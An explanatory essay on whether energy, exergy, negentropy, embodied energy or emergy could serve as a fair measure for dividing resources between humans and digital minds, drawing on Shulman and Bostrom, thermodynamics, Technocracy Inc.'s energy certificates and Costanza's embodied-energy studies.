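# Energy and free energy as a measure of fair shares between humans and digital minds

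## What does it mean to measure fair shares in energy?

Measuring fair shares in energy means recording each party's share in joules rather than in dollars or well-being. The idea is especially appealing when some of the parties are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Humans and digital minds have few needs in common that could be measured on a single scale, but both need energy.

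In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Scarcity would then give us, they write, "a powerful argument for favoring the latter". The same energy could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. These figures are hypothetical and illustrate a broader claim, that a digital life will probably become far cheaper to support than a human one. Shulman and Bostrom expect computer hardware to keep getting cheaper. Virtual goods also tend to cost less than houses and cars, and a program does not fall ill or grow old.

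### Who the digital minds are

The argument depends on digital minds having moral status, so it assumes that some digital systems have or will have it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) defines moral status in the usual way: a being has it if and only if the being or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Contemporary egalitarians similarly mostly take the equal worth of persons as given and focus on what follows from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025).

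*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. This excludes a system that has interests but feels nothing. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about such minds. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 20% likely that someone would create one by 2030. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already find digital minds plausible or important, so these numbers justify little more than thinking the question through in advance.

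Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. (They call a being with higher moral status than a human a super-patient, which is a different and more controversial idea.) The ten minds in their example could qualify even if each had an ordinary inner life, because each needs so few resources. Caviola and Saad instead use super-beneficiary for a being whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. They asked how much of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times human capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%. This reflects scepticism about minds with such large capacities, but it doesn't apply to minds that need few resources, which are enough to produce the month-for-a-year problem.

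### Measure, rule and claimants

The arithmetic in Shulman and Bostrom's example does not by itself settle what is fair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets out, theories of fair division differ in what they distribute (the measure), who receives it (the claimants) and on what basis (the rule). Energy is a candidate only for the measure. The word "equal" also leaves something unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) treats it as an incomplete predicate, which has no definite meaning until someone says in what respect things are equal. Two people who are equal in weight, for example, can differ in everything else.

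In this hypothetical case, the measure is fixed, and each of ten digital minds needs 1/120 as much energy per month as a human does. The human and the ten minds all want the same supply of energy, which is enough to keep the human going for a month.

If the rule is equal joules per head, everyone gets one eleventh of the energy, which keeps the human alive for less than three days and runs each digital mind for nearly eleven months. If the rule is equal time, everyone gets about 28 days, and the human uses 92% of the energy. If the rule is to maximize the total months lived, the human gets nothing and the ten minds get a full year each. The first two rules can both reasonably be called equal, and Aristotle had names for the difference. Numerical equality gives each person the same quantity. Proportional equality gives shares in the same ratio as some relevant feature of the people, so if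 two parties have the feature in amounts *X* and *Y*, their shares *X′* and *Y′* satisfy *X/Y = X′/Y′*. If the relevant feature is the energy a being needs to stay alive, then giving a human 120 times as much energy as a digital mind counts as equal treatment.

"Equal benefit" is ambiguous here. It can mean that everyone ends up with the same benefit, which is the 28-day outcome. Shulman and Bostrom, discussing a basic income rather than energy, seem to mean nearly the reverse when they describe rationing on an equal-benefits basis, where a given benefit counts the same whoever receives it. The money then goes to whoever is cheapest to benefit, so a digital mind gets a year of life where a human would have got a day. They compare this with an equal stipend, which sounds safer for humans but falls below what a human can live on as digital minds multiply and a fixed budget is split among more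 recipients.

Fair shares depend as much on who counts as a claimant as on the rule for dividing the energy. If only humans count, the human keeps the whole month's energy. If the ten digital minds are exact copies of one program, somebody has to decide whether they make ten claimants or one, because measuring their energy use can't settle it. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the ten count as one claimant under equal joules, the human's share rises from under three days to about fifteen, while each copy still gets six months.

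Getting from "these joules would sustain more digital life" to "favour the digital minds" takes at least two further premises, so a person could accept every number in the example and still reject the conclusion. One premise is that more months of life are better, regardless of who lives them. The other is that a month of digital life counts as much as a month of human life. Both are respectable positions, but plenty of people reject the first, and Shulman and Bostrom grant that many ethical theories deny any duty to give resources to whichever being would gain the most.

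### Why anyone would want a physical unit

The best reason to measure shares in energy, even though it settles so little, comes from what philosophers call the index problem. Any rule that calls for equal shares of goods needs some way to tell when two bundles of goods are equal. The simplest way is to give everyone the same bundle, such as the four oranges, six apples and a bike in the *Distributive Justice* entry's example. This works badly even among humans, since people who prefer apples will want to swap, and nearly everyone could be better off with a different bundle without making anyone else worse off. It can't work at all between a human and a digital mind, which has no use for fruit or a bike. Comparing their shares requires a common index, and energy is one of the few things they both depend on.

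Money is the usual index. People already use it, and it lets the apple-lover and the orange-lover trade. But prices change for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's needs. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) describe how the price of a fixed level of language-model performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. (A token is a fragment of text, typically three or four characters, that a model reads or writes.) Part of the fall came from better chips and smaller models, which save energy. The rest came from better training methods and from competition that lowered sellers' margins, neither of which saved energy. A fixed dollar allowance for machine thinking would have bought a thousand times as much after three years, without anybody deciding that it should. A share in joules would have removed the effect of the margins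 but not the effect of the efficiency gains. A joule is therefore a steadier unit than a dollar only in that the quantity of energy stays fixed, while what a computer can do with it keeps growing.

Welfare is the other obvious candidate, and many philosophers think it is the only one that ultimately matters, because in their view goods have value only insofar as they make someone's life go better. But welfare is hard to compare between lives. Economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function *u*, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. If *u* describes the agent's choices correctly, so does *a·u + b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The choices determine the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them, but not the scale. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the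 same agent's other preferences, and comparing agents requires some extra structure.

We supply that structure roughly between humans, by asking people how much something hurts and by relying on the similarity of their bodies and histories to ours. Much of that support is missing for a program. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that it even makes sense to credit one mind with a thousand times the welfare capacity of another. Designers could also tamper with the measure. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, satisfying such a mind takes very few resources, and whoever builds it has some control over how much welfare is counted.

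The size of a joule does not depend on anyone's tastes, and a meter measures energy the same way whether the socket feeds a kettle or a server. Nobody has to compare inner lives to read the meter. But energy is an input that no one wants for its own sake, and two beings can get very different amounts of life or happiness from the same number of joules. It therefore remains doubtful that an energy measure is neutral between humans and digital minds.

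A unit fixed by physics also appeals to people who are not philosophers. In late 2025 Elon Musk told a podcast that "Energy is the true currency", adding that nobody can pass a law and suddenly have a lot of energy (transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*). He is right that legislation cannot create energy, but it can decide who goes without. On the same podcast he predicted that money would disappear once AI and robots could meet every human need. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, objected that something would still have to decide who gets the larger home in the better location. Musk was talking about a currency for an age of plenty, not about fair shares, but Royle's objection applies to both.

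Governments and utilities already make such decisions, though no digital minds are yet claiming a share. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an American order of October 2026 lets a power distributor direct "large-load customers" to back-up power if necessary. Around Lake Tahoe, a utility with 49,000 customers has to replace three-quarters of its power after May 2027 because its main supplier will not continue the contract. Carollo reports in *Nevada utility to Lake Tahoe* that the supplier has spoken of "unprecedented" demand from data centres. In the Tahoe Daily Tribune's *Data centers and energy suppliers*, a spokesperson for the supplier replies that the utility was always going to have to find its own supply eventually. Both companies can read the same meters, but they disagree about who owes what to whom.

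### Joules, watts and where to draw the line

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. The physicist David MacKay, who was chief scientific adviser to Britain's energy department, preferred the kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, which equals 3.6 million joules. In *Sustainable Energy*, MacKay (2010) wanted every barrel of oil and every petajoule converted into kilowatt-hours and divided by the number of people, so that anyone could check whether a plan added up. A 40-watt bulb uses about one kilowatt-hour in 24 hours. A day's food contains about three, a hot bath takes five, and driving 100 kilometres in an average American car takes 80. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that producing one token takes about 1.8 joules, so a kilowatt-hour is enough for about two million tokens. MacKay separated measuring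 energy use from prescribing it. He wrote that he had given up recommending lifestyle changes and asked only that the numbers add up.

Energy varies in quality. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do many things that a kilowatt-hour of heat in lukewarm bathwater cannot, so it may be better to measure shares in free energy (the part of a store of energy that can do work in given surroundings) or negentropy (how far a system's entropy lies below its possible maximum).

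The larger complication is where to draw the system boundary, which determines whose share each use of energy counts toward. Measured at the battery, MacKay's electric car needs about 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, a quarter of what the petrol car burns. But if the electricity comes from a power station that turns only 30% of its fuel's energy into current, the same trip uses nearly 70 kilowatt-hours of fuel, and most of the advantage is gone. For a digital mind that runs on grid electricity, we must likewise decide whether to count the fuel burned to generate it. We must also decide whether to count training, the long computation that produces the model. The figure of 1.8 joules per token covers only the running of a finished model, and Litowitz and colleagues estimate that training takes 30 to 40% of the electricity that AI uses.

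The human figure depends even more on what is counted. A person's food comes to three kilowatt-hours a day, or 125 watts. In MacKay's figures, total American energy use came to 250 kilowatt-hours a day per person, or about 10,000 watts, because it includes transport, heating and the manufacture of everything people buy. For the month-for-a-year example to hold, each digital mind would have to run on about one watt if we count only the human's food, and on about 87 watts if we count an equal share of all American energy use.

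## Which quantity should be counted: energy, free energy or negentropy?

The first law of thermodynamics states that the total amount of energy never changes. *Exergy Use in the Built Environment Basics and Analyses* points out that the common statement that we consume energy conflicts with this law. A digital mind that draws a megajoule of electricity (about 0.28 kilowatt-hours) releases a megajoule of heat. An adult whose weight is steady likewise gives back nearly all the energy in their food, mostly as body heat. If we subtracted the energy each gave back, a human and a digital mind would both have a monthly total near zero.

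Humans and digital minds use up energy's capacity to do work, such as lifting a weight or pushing a current through a chip. Work can turn entirely into heat, but only part of any heat can turn back into work. *The Influence of Thermodynamic Ideas on Ecological Economics* (Hammond and Winnett, 2009) uses the engineers' term exergy for the part of an energy supply that can do work as it comes into balance with its surroundings. Every real process destroys some exergy, so it makes sense to say that someone has consumed it.

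### A megajoule of electricity and a megajoule of warm water

Suppose a source supplies heat *Q* at a steady temperature *T*, and the surroundings are at a lower temperature *T₀*. Both are absolute temperatures, in kelvin (a 20 °C room is at 293 K). The heat carries entropy *Q/T* out of the source, where entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what we can observe of it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so an engine running on this heat must pass at least *Q/T* of entropy to the surroundings, by releasing at least *Q·T₀/T* of heat there. At most the remaining fraction of the heat, 1 − *T₀/T*, can become work.

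A megajoule of electricity can do a megajoule of work. A megajoule of heat from water kept at 40 °C (313 K) in a 20 °C (293 K) room can do at most 1 − 293/313 of that, or about 64 kilojoules. If nothing keeps the water at 40 °C, the limit is lower, because the water cools as it gives off heat. About 12 litres of water give off a megajoule as they cool from 40 °C to 20 °C, and that heat can do at most about 33 kilojoules of work.

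Conversely, an ideal heat pump could take 64 kilojoules of electricity, draw another 936 kilojoules of heat from the room and deliver a megajoule at 40 °C. Warmth therefore takes little exergy to provide, and humans need a lot of it, whereas a computer has no use for it. If a human received a megajoule of heat in warm water and a digital mind received a megajoule of electricity, their shares would be equal in energy, but the digital mind would have received at least fifteen times as much exergy.

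Whether this helps the human depends on the system boundary. Hammond and Winnett mention gas boilers, which have a high energy efficiency but a very low exergy efficiency, because they warm water with fuel that could have driven an engine. The human's exergy use is therefore small if we count the heat that reaches the radiator, but almost the full megajoule if we count the gas. Switching from energy to exergy changes the figure for food less, because nearly all of food's chemical energy is available for work. A person's diet of 125 watts is still close to 125 watts when measured as exergy.

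Free energy is closely related to exergy. Ecologists use Gibbs free energy, *G = H − TS*, where *H* is enthalpy (roughly, the energy that a quantity of matter carries), *T* is temperature and *S* is entropy. Exergy is *E = (H − H₀) − T₀(S − S₀)*, where the zeros mark the values that the same matter would have in equilibrium with its surroundings. Hammond and Winnett consider the two interchangeable for most practical purposes, and they change by the same amount when the matter is at the temperature of its surroundings.

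Calculating exergy does require somebody to define the surroundings. Many engineers assume 25 °C, an analysis of Sweden used 15 °C, and an analysis of Britain's energy system that Hammond worked on used −1 °C, a typical design temperature for British winters. Against −1 °C, a megajoule of heat at 40 °C can do 131 kilojoules of work, about twice as much as in the 20 °C room. Without an agreed reference temperature, the same hot bath would use up more of a person's share in Norway than in Kenya.

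### Negentropy

Negentropy measures the same capacity without referring to energy. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) defines it as *S_max − S*, where *S_max* is the most entropy a store could have with the same energy. Two tanks of water at different temperatures have negentropy, because an engine can run on the flow of heat between them. The engine stops once the tanks reach the same temperature, although the water still holds all the energy that the engine did not deliver as work.

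Temperature is the conversion factor between negentropy and free energy. If waste heat goes into surroundings at temperature *T*, removing entropy Δ*S* takes work of at least *T*Δ*S*. One bit of entropy is about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. In a 20 °C room, the megajoule of electricity therefore corresponds to about 3.6 × 10²⁶ bits, and the megajoule of heat at 40 °C to about 2.3 × 10²⁵. The ratio between the two is the same as in exergy. As long as everyone lives and computes at the same surrounding temperature, counting bits of negentropy gives the same shares as counting joules of exergy.

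The two can differ when a resource contains hardly any energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that an orderly store of spins, a magnetic property of particles, can be used in place of energy to erase information. Blank computer memory is a more familiar example. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, imagine a machine that receives a memory register already set to zeros and copies data into it by a reversible operation, which can release as little heat as we like. If the zeros aren't counted, the machine seems to learn without using up any resource, so Takahashi and Hayashi insist on counting freshly blanked memory.

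For now this loophole is tiny. A blank terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, equivalent at room temperature to about 23 billionths of a joule of free energy. Manufacturing the drive takes far more. Memory would matter to a fair division only if digital minds ran close to the physical limits of computing.

### How temperature changes what a joule can buy

Erasing a bit of information pushes at least one bit of entropy into the surroundings, and the heat that goes with it is proportional to their temperature. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At half the temperature, a joule can therefore pay for twice as many erasures. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, puts the minimum at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ at 10 K, so a machine near the limit could do thirty times as much irreversible computing per joule in the colder place. (Irreversible computing is computing that discards information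 along the way.)

Garrett, an astronomer, wants to search for alien computers on the outskirts of planetary systems, where objects stay cold without refrigeration. At 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object settles at about 28 K, and at 550 times that distance, at 12 K. But cold objects radiate heat very slowly. By Garrett's figures, getting rid of one watt takes a radiator of about 10 square centimetres at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. A digital mind out there would use less energy but a great deal of material and space, which a count of energy alone would leave out.

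A digital mind on Earth can't get the same thirtyfold gain by running in a refrigerator, because the refrigerator has to release the chip's heat at the higher temperature outside. To remove heat *Q* from a chip at temperature *T* and release it at *T₀*, even a perfect refrigerator needs work *Q(T₀ − T)/T*. Together, the chip and refrigerator use *Q·T₀/T*. For a single erasure at the limit, *Q* is proportional to *T*, so *T* cancels and the total is the same as if the chip had stayed at room temperature. At 10 K the chip releases a thirtieth as much heat per bit, but the chip and refrigerator together use thirty joules for each joule of that heat.

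Real refrigerators are too inefficient to make cooling worthwhile. DeBenedictis (2019), in *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics*, puts the total energy use at about 1,000 joules for each joule of heat released at 4 K, compared with 75 for a perfect refrigerator. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of alternative computing hardware, reports that cooling and support equipment dominate the energy budget of superconducting circuits. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, compares a conventional 5-megawatt data centre, which spends $4.4 million a year on electricity, with a replacement cooled by liquid nitrogen. The replacement might need only 111 kilowatts, but it would boil off 18 million kilograms of nitrogen a year, which also costs $4.4 million.

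Cold computers may still save energy on Earth for other reasons. Conventional processors use much of their power to move information rather than to calculate. The Belgian research centre imec is developing superconducting processors, whose wires have no electrical resistance. The design in imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* would use one kilowatt in the cold and the equivalent of 500 kilowatts at room temperature, but imec still forecasts that it would beat today's chips. This is possible because today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, so a new design can save a lot of energy without lowering the limit.

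A civilization could also get colder surroundings by waiting. The background radiation that fills the universe is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations might save their energy for over a trillion years, until each joule could support roughly 10³⁰ times as much computing. Bennett and colleagues reply that this confuses energy with free energy. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy from computing has to go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of hot and cold bodies that are out of balance with one another, and a civilization can move its entropy into those instead. It can then use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of data, now or later. Waiting would allow more computing only after the civilization had taken control of all the matter within its reach and used up the imbalances in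 that matter.

I think the objection is right and matters for fair shares, because equal shares in joules give an unrecorded advantage to anyone who can dump heat somewhere cold. Only digital minds can benefit, since a human body has to stay at about 310 K. Counting negentropy includes the cold in their share. Turning a joule into heat at 300 K uses about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of negentropy, and doing so at 10 K uses thirty times as many.

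### Dyson's measure of a mind

Negentropy measures a resource, whereas the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Time without end* (1979), used entropy to measure the mind that uses the resource. He wanted to know whether life could continue forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He described each creature by a number *Q* (unrelated to the *Q* for heat above), the entropy it produces per moment of subjective time. *Q* represents how much information the creature has to process to stay alive for one moment of awareness.

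Dyson assumed that a human dissipates 200 watts at a temperature of 300 K and that a moment of consciousness lasts about a second. The body then produces 200/300, or 0.67, joules per kelvin of entropy per moment. Dividing this by 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin for each bit gives 7 × 10²² bits, which Dyson rounded to 10²³.

Dyson then assumed a scaling law: if a creature were copied exactly, quantum state by quantum state, but with all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences as the original, more slowly by that factor. A copy of a human at 30 K would take ten seconds to have one second of the original's experience, and would run on 2 watts instead of 200. Each second of experience would use 20 joules rather than 200, so a fixed share of energy would support ten times as much subjective life, spread over a hundred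 times as many years.

This assumes that consciousness depends on a mind's structure and not on what it is made of. Dyson adopted that as a working hypothesis because he was a philosophical optimist. If he was wrong, minds need warmth and liquid water, and no copy at 30 K would be conscious. He also acknowledged that no experiment could test the scaling law. Using this law and assuming long periods of hibernation, he calculated that about eight hours of the Sun's output could sustain a society as complex as present-day humanity forever. But he assumed that the universe could cool without limit. According to Sandberg and colleagues, an accelerating expansion leaves a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, so any finite supply of energy can power only a finite amount of irreversible computing.

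Even if we grant the scaling law, *Q* is a strange basis for fair shares, because it counts all of a creature's waste heat as if it were part of its awareness. The 200 watts are for the whole body, but the brain uses only about 20, which would reduce the human figure to roughly 10²² bits. Somebody climbing stairs produces more entropy per second than somebody reading, but is presumably no more conscious. Two digital minds could think the same thoughts on different chips, and the one with the less efficient chip would have the higher *Q*. If shares were proportional to *Q*, a mind could increase its share by wasting energy. Dyson was estimating what survival requires, and for that purpose an order of magnitude was enough.

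### Counting the energy behind a good

A loaf of bread contains much less energy than farmers, millers, bakers and lorry drivers used to get it to the table. Embodied energy is all the energy used to make and deliver a product, including the energy that suppliers used. Hammond and Winnett describe how analysts trace it from cradle to grave, ideally starting with the oil in the well or the coal in the mine. The most detailed method follows a product through each stage of its manufacture. Another uses national tables of what industries buy from one another, which include indirect purchases but group many products together. Honest analysts can get different totals for the same loaf, depending on which method they use and how far back they choose to go. The bakery needed an oven, for example, the oven needed steel and the steelworks needed machines.

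The ecologist Howard Odum's measure, emergy, is all the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that nature and people have used directly and indirectly to make something. Its unit is the solar emjoule. Suppose that 1,000 joules of sunlight grow 10 joules of grass, which feeds an animal that provides 1 joule of meat. If nothing else goes into it, that joule of meat has an emergy of 1,000 solar emjoules, while a joule of the grass has 100. Exergy falls at each step, but the emergy behind each remaining joule rises, because emergy measures what it took to make a good rather than what we could still do with it. According to Hammond and Winnett, Odum thought that the engineers who favoured exergy were heading in the wrong direction. Some of his contemporaries also hoped that energy could explain economic value, which is a much stronger claim than that it can measure a share.

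For humans and computers that share a planet, exergy seems to me the best unit for recording what each receives. It distinguishes a joule of electricity from a joule of heat in warm water, and it requires only a meter and an agreed reference temperature. Negentropy becomes worth the extra effort when some parties can release their heat somewhere much colder than others can. Counting embodied energy mainly widens the system boundary to include the whole supply chain, which analysts can also do with exergy. As the table shows, the choice of unit changes who benefits from equal shares.

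| Unit | What it counts | Whom it tends to help |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (joules) | All energy received, whatever its quality | Digital minds, because humans take part of their share as low-grade heat |
| Exergy or free energy (joules) | The work that the energy could do in agreed surroundings | Humans who need warmth, if the ledger charges for the heat delivered and not for the fuel burned |
| Negentropy (bits) | The entropy that a resource can absorb, including the value of cold surroundings and blank memory | Humans, when digital minds have access to colder places |
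| Dyson's *Q* (bits per subjective moment) | The entropy that a mind produces in each moment of its experience | Humans and inefficient machines if shares are proportional to *Q*; minds with a low *Q* if everyone gets the same number of bits |
| Embodied energy (joules) | All the energy used to produce a good or sustain a life, including by suppliers | Whoever needs less from suppliers, which is probably digital minds unless making their chips and training them takes a great deal |
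| Emergy (solar emjoules) | The sunlight, or its equivalent, behind a good | Probably digital minds that run on solar panels, because crops store so little of the sunlight they receive |

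## Who has proposed energy or negentropy as a measure of value, and how did critics answer?

People have hoped to explain economic value in terms of energy since at least the 1880s. The Ukrainian socialist Sergei Podolinsky tried to measure human labour as a flow of energy, and in 1882 Friedrich Engels told Karl Marx that nobody could calculate the energy value of an industrial product from its production costs. Later writers found ways to calculate it, at least roughly, but had more trouble showing what followed from the result.

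### Technocracy's energy certificates

The most detailed plan for sharing out energy came from Technocracy Inc., an American movement that wanted scientists and engineers to run the economy instead of politicians and businessmen. Its textbook, *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), set out the plan. The geologist M. King Hubbert, who later became famous for predicting when American oil production would peak, probably wrote much of the book. The technocrats thought that mechanization had caused the Depression. Machines could make enough for everyone, but people earned money by the hour of labour, and the machines needed fewer hours every year, so goods went unsold while people went without them.

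Under the plan in the *Technocracy Study Course*, a central body first decides how much energy North America can use over two years. It subtracts the energy needed for shared purposes such as roads, houses, hospitals, schools, local transport and the care of children. Adults then share the remainder equally. The course's example is 100,000 kilocalories per person per day, about 116 kilowatt-hours, or a steady 4,800 watts. That is nearly 40 times the energy in a person's food and a little under half of MacKay's figure for all American energy use per person.

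The planners value every good by the energy used to make it. For a factory's product, they divide the energy the factory uses in some period by the number of items it makes in that period. A 15-mile trip in a Ford takes about as much energy as a gallon of petrol contains, and somewhat more if the valves are worn. Unlike a money price, this value can change only when the process that provides the good or service changes.

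*The Energy Certificate* (Technocracy Inc., 1938) shows a specimen certificate for a man who works on the blowing engines of a blast furnace. At five past nine one evening he buys a pair of size 11 shoes, which takes 23 units from his balance of 13,090. The certificate also records his sex, age group, district and job. Technocracy Inc. mentioned, apparently as an advantage, that the authorities could trace a person's movements across the continent from their purchases.

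Nobody could save, lend, sell or give away a certificate. To explain why, the technocrats imagined a government that issues $200 billion for people to spend on $200 billion of goods. If people save some of the money, goods pile up and factories cut production. If prices rise during the year, the money no longer buys everything. Since money can change hands, some people will get hold of other people's, use it for bribes and eventually buy control of the system. They argued that a certificate that is worthless to anyone else and expires at the end of the budget period avoids these problems. If the budget allowed for four billion tons of coal and people wanted only three billion tons' worth of goods, the last billion would stay in the ground. The technocrats set the budget period at two years because the continent's full industrial cycle, including the growing time of Cuban sugar cane, took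 somewhat longer than one. The 1938 pamphlet shortened the period to 14 or 15 months.

The technocrats proposed equal shares because they expected an equal share to be more than most adults could find time to consume, which left no point in unequal ones, and because equal incomes made the bookkeeping simpler. Their reasons didn't come from the choice of energy as the measure or from a belief in equality, which they dismissed along with democracy as useless for designing anything. Technocracy Inc. said that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". The scheme is therefore a poor precedent for dividing scarce energy between humans and digital minds, since it hardly matters whether shares are fair when there is more than anybody can use.

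Technocracy Inc. also left the energy of human bodies out of the calculation, because it was less than 2% of the total. That was reasonable for an economy full of steelworks. But when humans share energy with a program that might run on a watt or two, a human's 125 watts of food is one of the largest amounts in the calculation.

The P2P Foundation attributes Technocracy's international fame to a connection with Columbia University and the flamboyance of the movement's leader, Howard Scott. In *The Technocrat* (1937), Technocracy Inc. recalled that its proposals had been front-page news in 1933 and complained that the public had accepted a "refutation" by the Brookings Institution without reading it. No government adopted the certificates. The textbook was last printed in 1947, but the movement was still campaigning in 1955, when it repeated the old arguments in a brief, *Energy Accounting*,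 and added that automation was bringing the age of abundance closer.

### Embodied energy and dollar value

The technocrats wanted energy costs to replace prices. Robert Costanza, an ecologist who had studied under Howard Odum, asked whether prices already follow energy costs. If they do, equal shares in joules would be nearly the same as equal shares in dollars, so switching to joules would achieve very little.

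Costanza used the national tables of industries' purchases, known as input-output tables. He assumed that the energy embodied in an industry's output equals the energy it takes directly plus the energy embodied in everything it buys. In a simplified form, with one product per industry, this is

*ε_j X_j = E_j + Σ_i ε_i U_ij*

where *X_j* is the output of industry *j* in dollars, *E_j* is its direct energy input, *U_ij* is what it buys from industry *i*, and *ε* is the energy embodied in a dollar's worth of a product. There is one such equation for each industry, so a computer can solve for all the values of *ε* at once. If prices followed energy perfectly, every *ε* would be the same.

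Costanza's 1980 paper compared embodied energy with dollar output across sectors of the American economy in three years between 1963 and the early 1970s. Embodied energy accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation in output when Costanza counted sunlight as an energy input and included the energy used to support labour and government. Without these, there was almost no correlation. Lavine and Butler (1982), in *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*, also counted sunlight and reported that embodied energy accounted for 92 to 99% of the variation across 87 sectors. In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, Costanza recalls that the journal *Science* rejected his 1980 paper without review, then reconsidered after the economist Herman Daly wrote to the editors. Daly disagreed with Costanza's interpretation but thought the paper deserved a reading.

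These percentages are less impressive than they look, because some sectors are thousands of times larger than others, and a large sector tends to buy more of everything, including energy. The values of *ε* show the relationship without this effect of size. *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen, 1984) includes tables for 1967 in which a dollar's worth of chemicals embodied about 100 kilowatt-hours and a dollar's worth of real estate about 9. Energy predicted the rough size of sectors well, but it would have been a bad guide to the dollar value of a particular purchase.

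The results also depended on which industry Costanza and Herendeen assigned a fuel's energy to. If they assigned it to the industry that extracted the fuel, a dollar of coal in 1967 embodied about 40 times as much energy as a dollar of food. If they assigned it to whoever burned the fuel, a dollar of coal embodied less energy than a dollar of food. Embodied energy correlated better with prices under the second method, which they defended as more consistent with how input-output tables treat transport.

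The most serious objection was to Costanza's treatment of households. Standard tables place households outside the productive economy, so they count no energy for wages. Costanza put households inside, so the energy used to provide what a carmaker's workers buy with their wages, such as food, heating and holidays, counts toward the energy embodied in the cars. Critics, including Herendeen himself in 1981, suspected that this choice alone produced the correlation.

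A small example shows why they were suspicious. Suppose that haircuts take 1 unit of fuel per dollar of sales and cars take 10. With households outside the boundary, a dollar of cars embodies ten times as much energy as a dollar of haircuts. Suppose also that both industries spend 70 cents of every dollar on wages, and that workers spend their wages equally on haircuts and cars. With households inside the boundary, a dollar of wages embodies 18.3 units, a dollar of haircuts 13.8 and a dollar of cars 22.8. Cars now embody only 1.65 times as much energy per dollar as haircuts, although fuel use has not changed, because the total for each product now includes the same 12.8 units from wages.

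Herendeen then joined Costanza to test the objection, first on a model with four sectors and then on the full model with 87. They concluded that the correlation was not merely a product of the arithmetic, except in one limited case, though they had no general proof. Their tests are a fair answer to the claim that a wide boundary would produce a strong correlation from any data. But they don't show whether the wide boundary is the right one, because that depends on what the accounts are for.

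Costanza's boundary seems to be the wrong one for measuring fair shares. He counts the energy in a worker's dinner as part of the energy used to make cars, but in a ledger of shares the dinner is part of what the worker receives. Counting it in both places would count the same energy twice. If we used his boundary for digital minds, the food eaten by the engineers who design their chips would count toward the digital minds' share.

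Few people liked Costanza's conclusion. Odum thought that money left out too much for the correlation to be real, and economists thought that energy was just one commodity among many. Costanza replied that energy is special because labour, land and capital all depend on one another, whereas energy is the only important input that reaches the Earth from outside. He later claimed only that embodied energy is a good measure of cost and that, because cost and price tend to converge in well-behaved markets, we should expect energy and dollars to be correlated. He no longer presented either embodied energy or national income as a full measure of what contributes to human well-being.

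### What the entropy law leaves out

Daly and his teacher Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen both rejected an energy theory of value, though they spent their careers urging economists to take thermodynamics seriously. In *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, Daly corrected economists who thought that the entropy law implied such a theory. Under that law, every production process uses up free energy, but the law doesn't determine how much anyone wants the product. A poisonous mushroom may take as much energy to grow as an edible one, but only the edible one is worth picking.

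Georgescu-Roegen (1979), in *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, attacked the view that only energy matters, which he called the "energetic" dogma, and replied that "matter matters, too". Tyres, for example, scatter rubber along the road as they wear, and plentiful electricity doesn't put it back. Critics have disputed his stronger claim that complete recycling would be impossible even with unlimited energy. His more basic point holds either way, because two goods can take the same energy to produce while one uses up a much rarer material. A generous energy allowance is of little use to a digital mind without chips to run on, or to a human without food.

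Land and location cause the same trouble for Technocracy's prices. Suppose two identical houses took the same energy to build, but one stands beside a lake. Their energy prices are the same, so more people will ask for the lake house than can live in it, and it will have to be allocated by an official, a queue or a lottery. Royle's question to Musk about who gets the better-located home applies here too. The technocrats boasted that energy cost "has no value connotations whatsoever". They were right, so nobody can use an energy price to find out who wants the house most.

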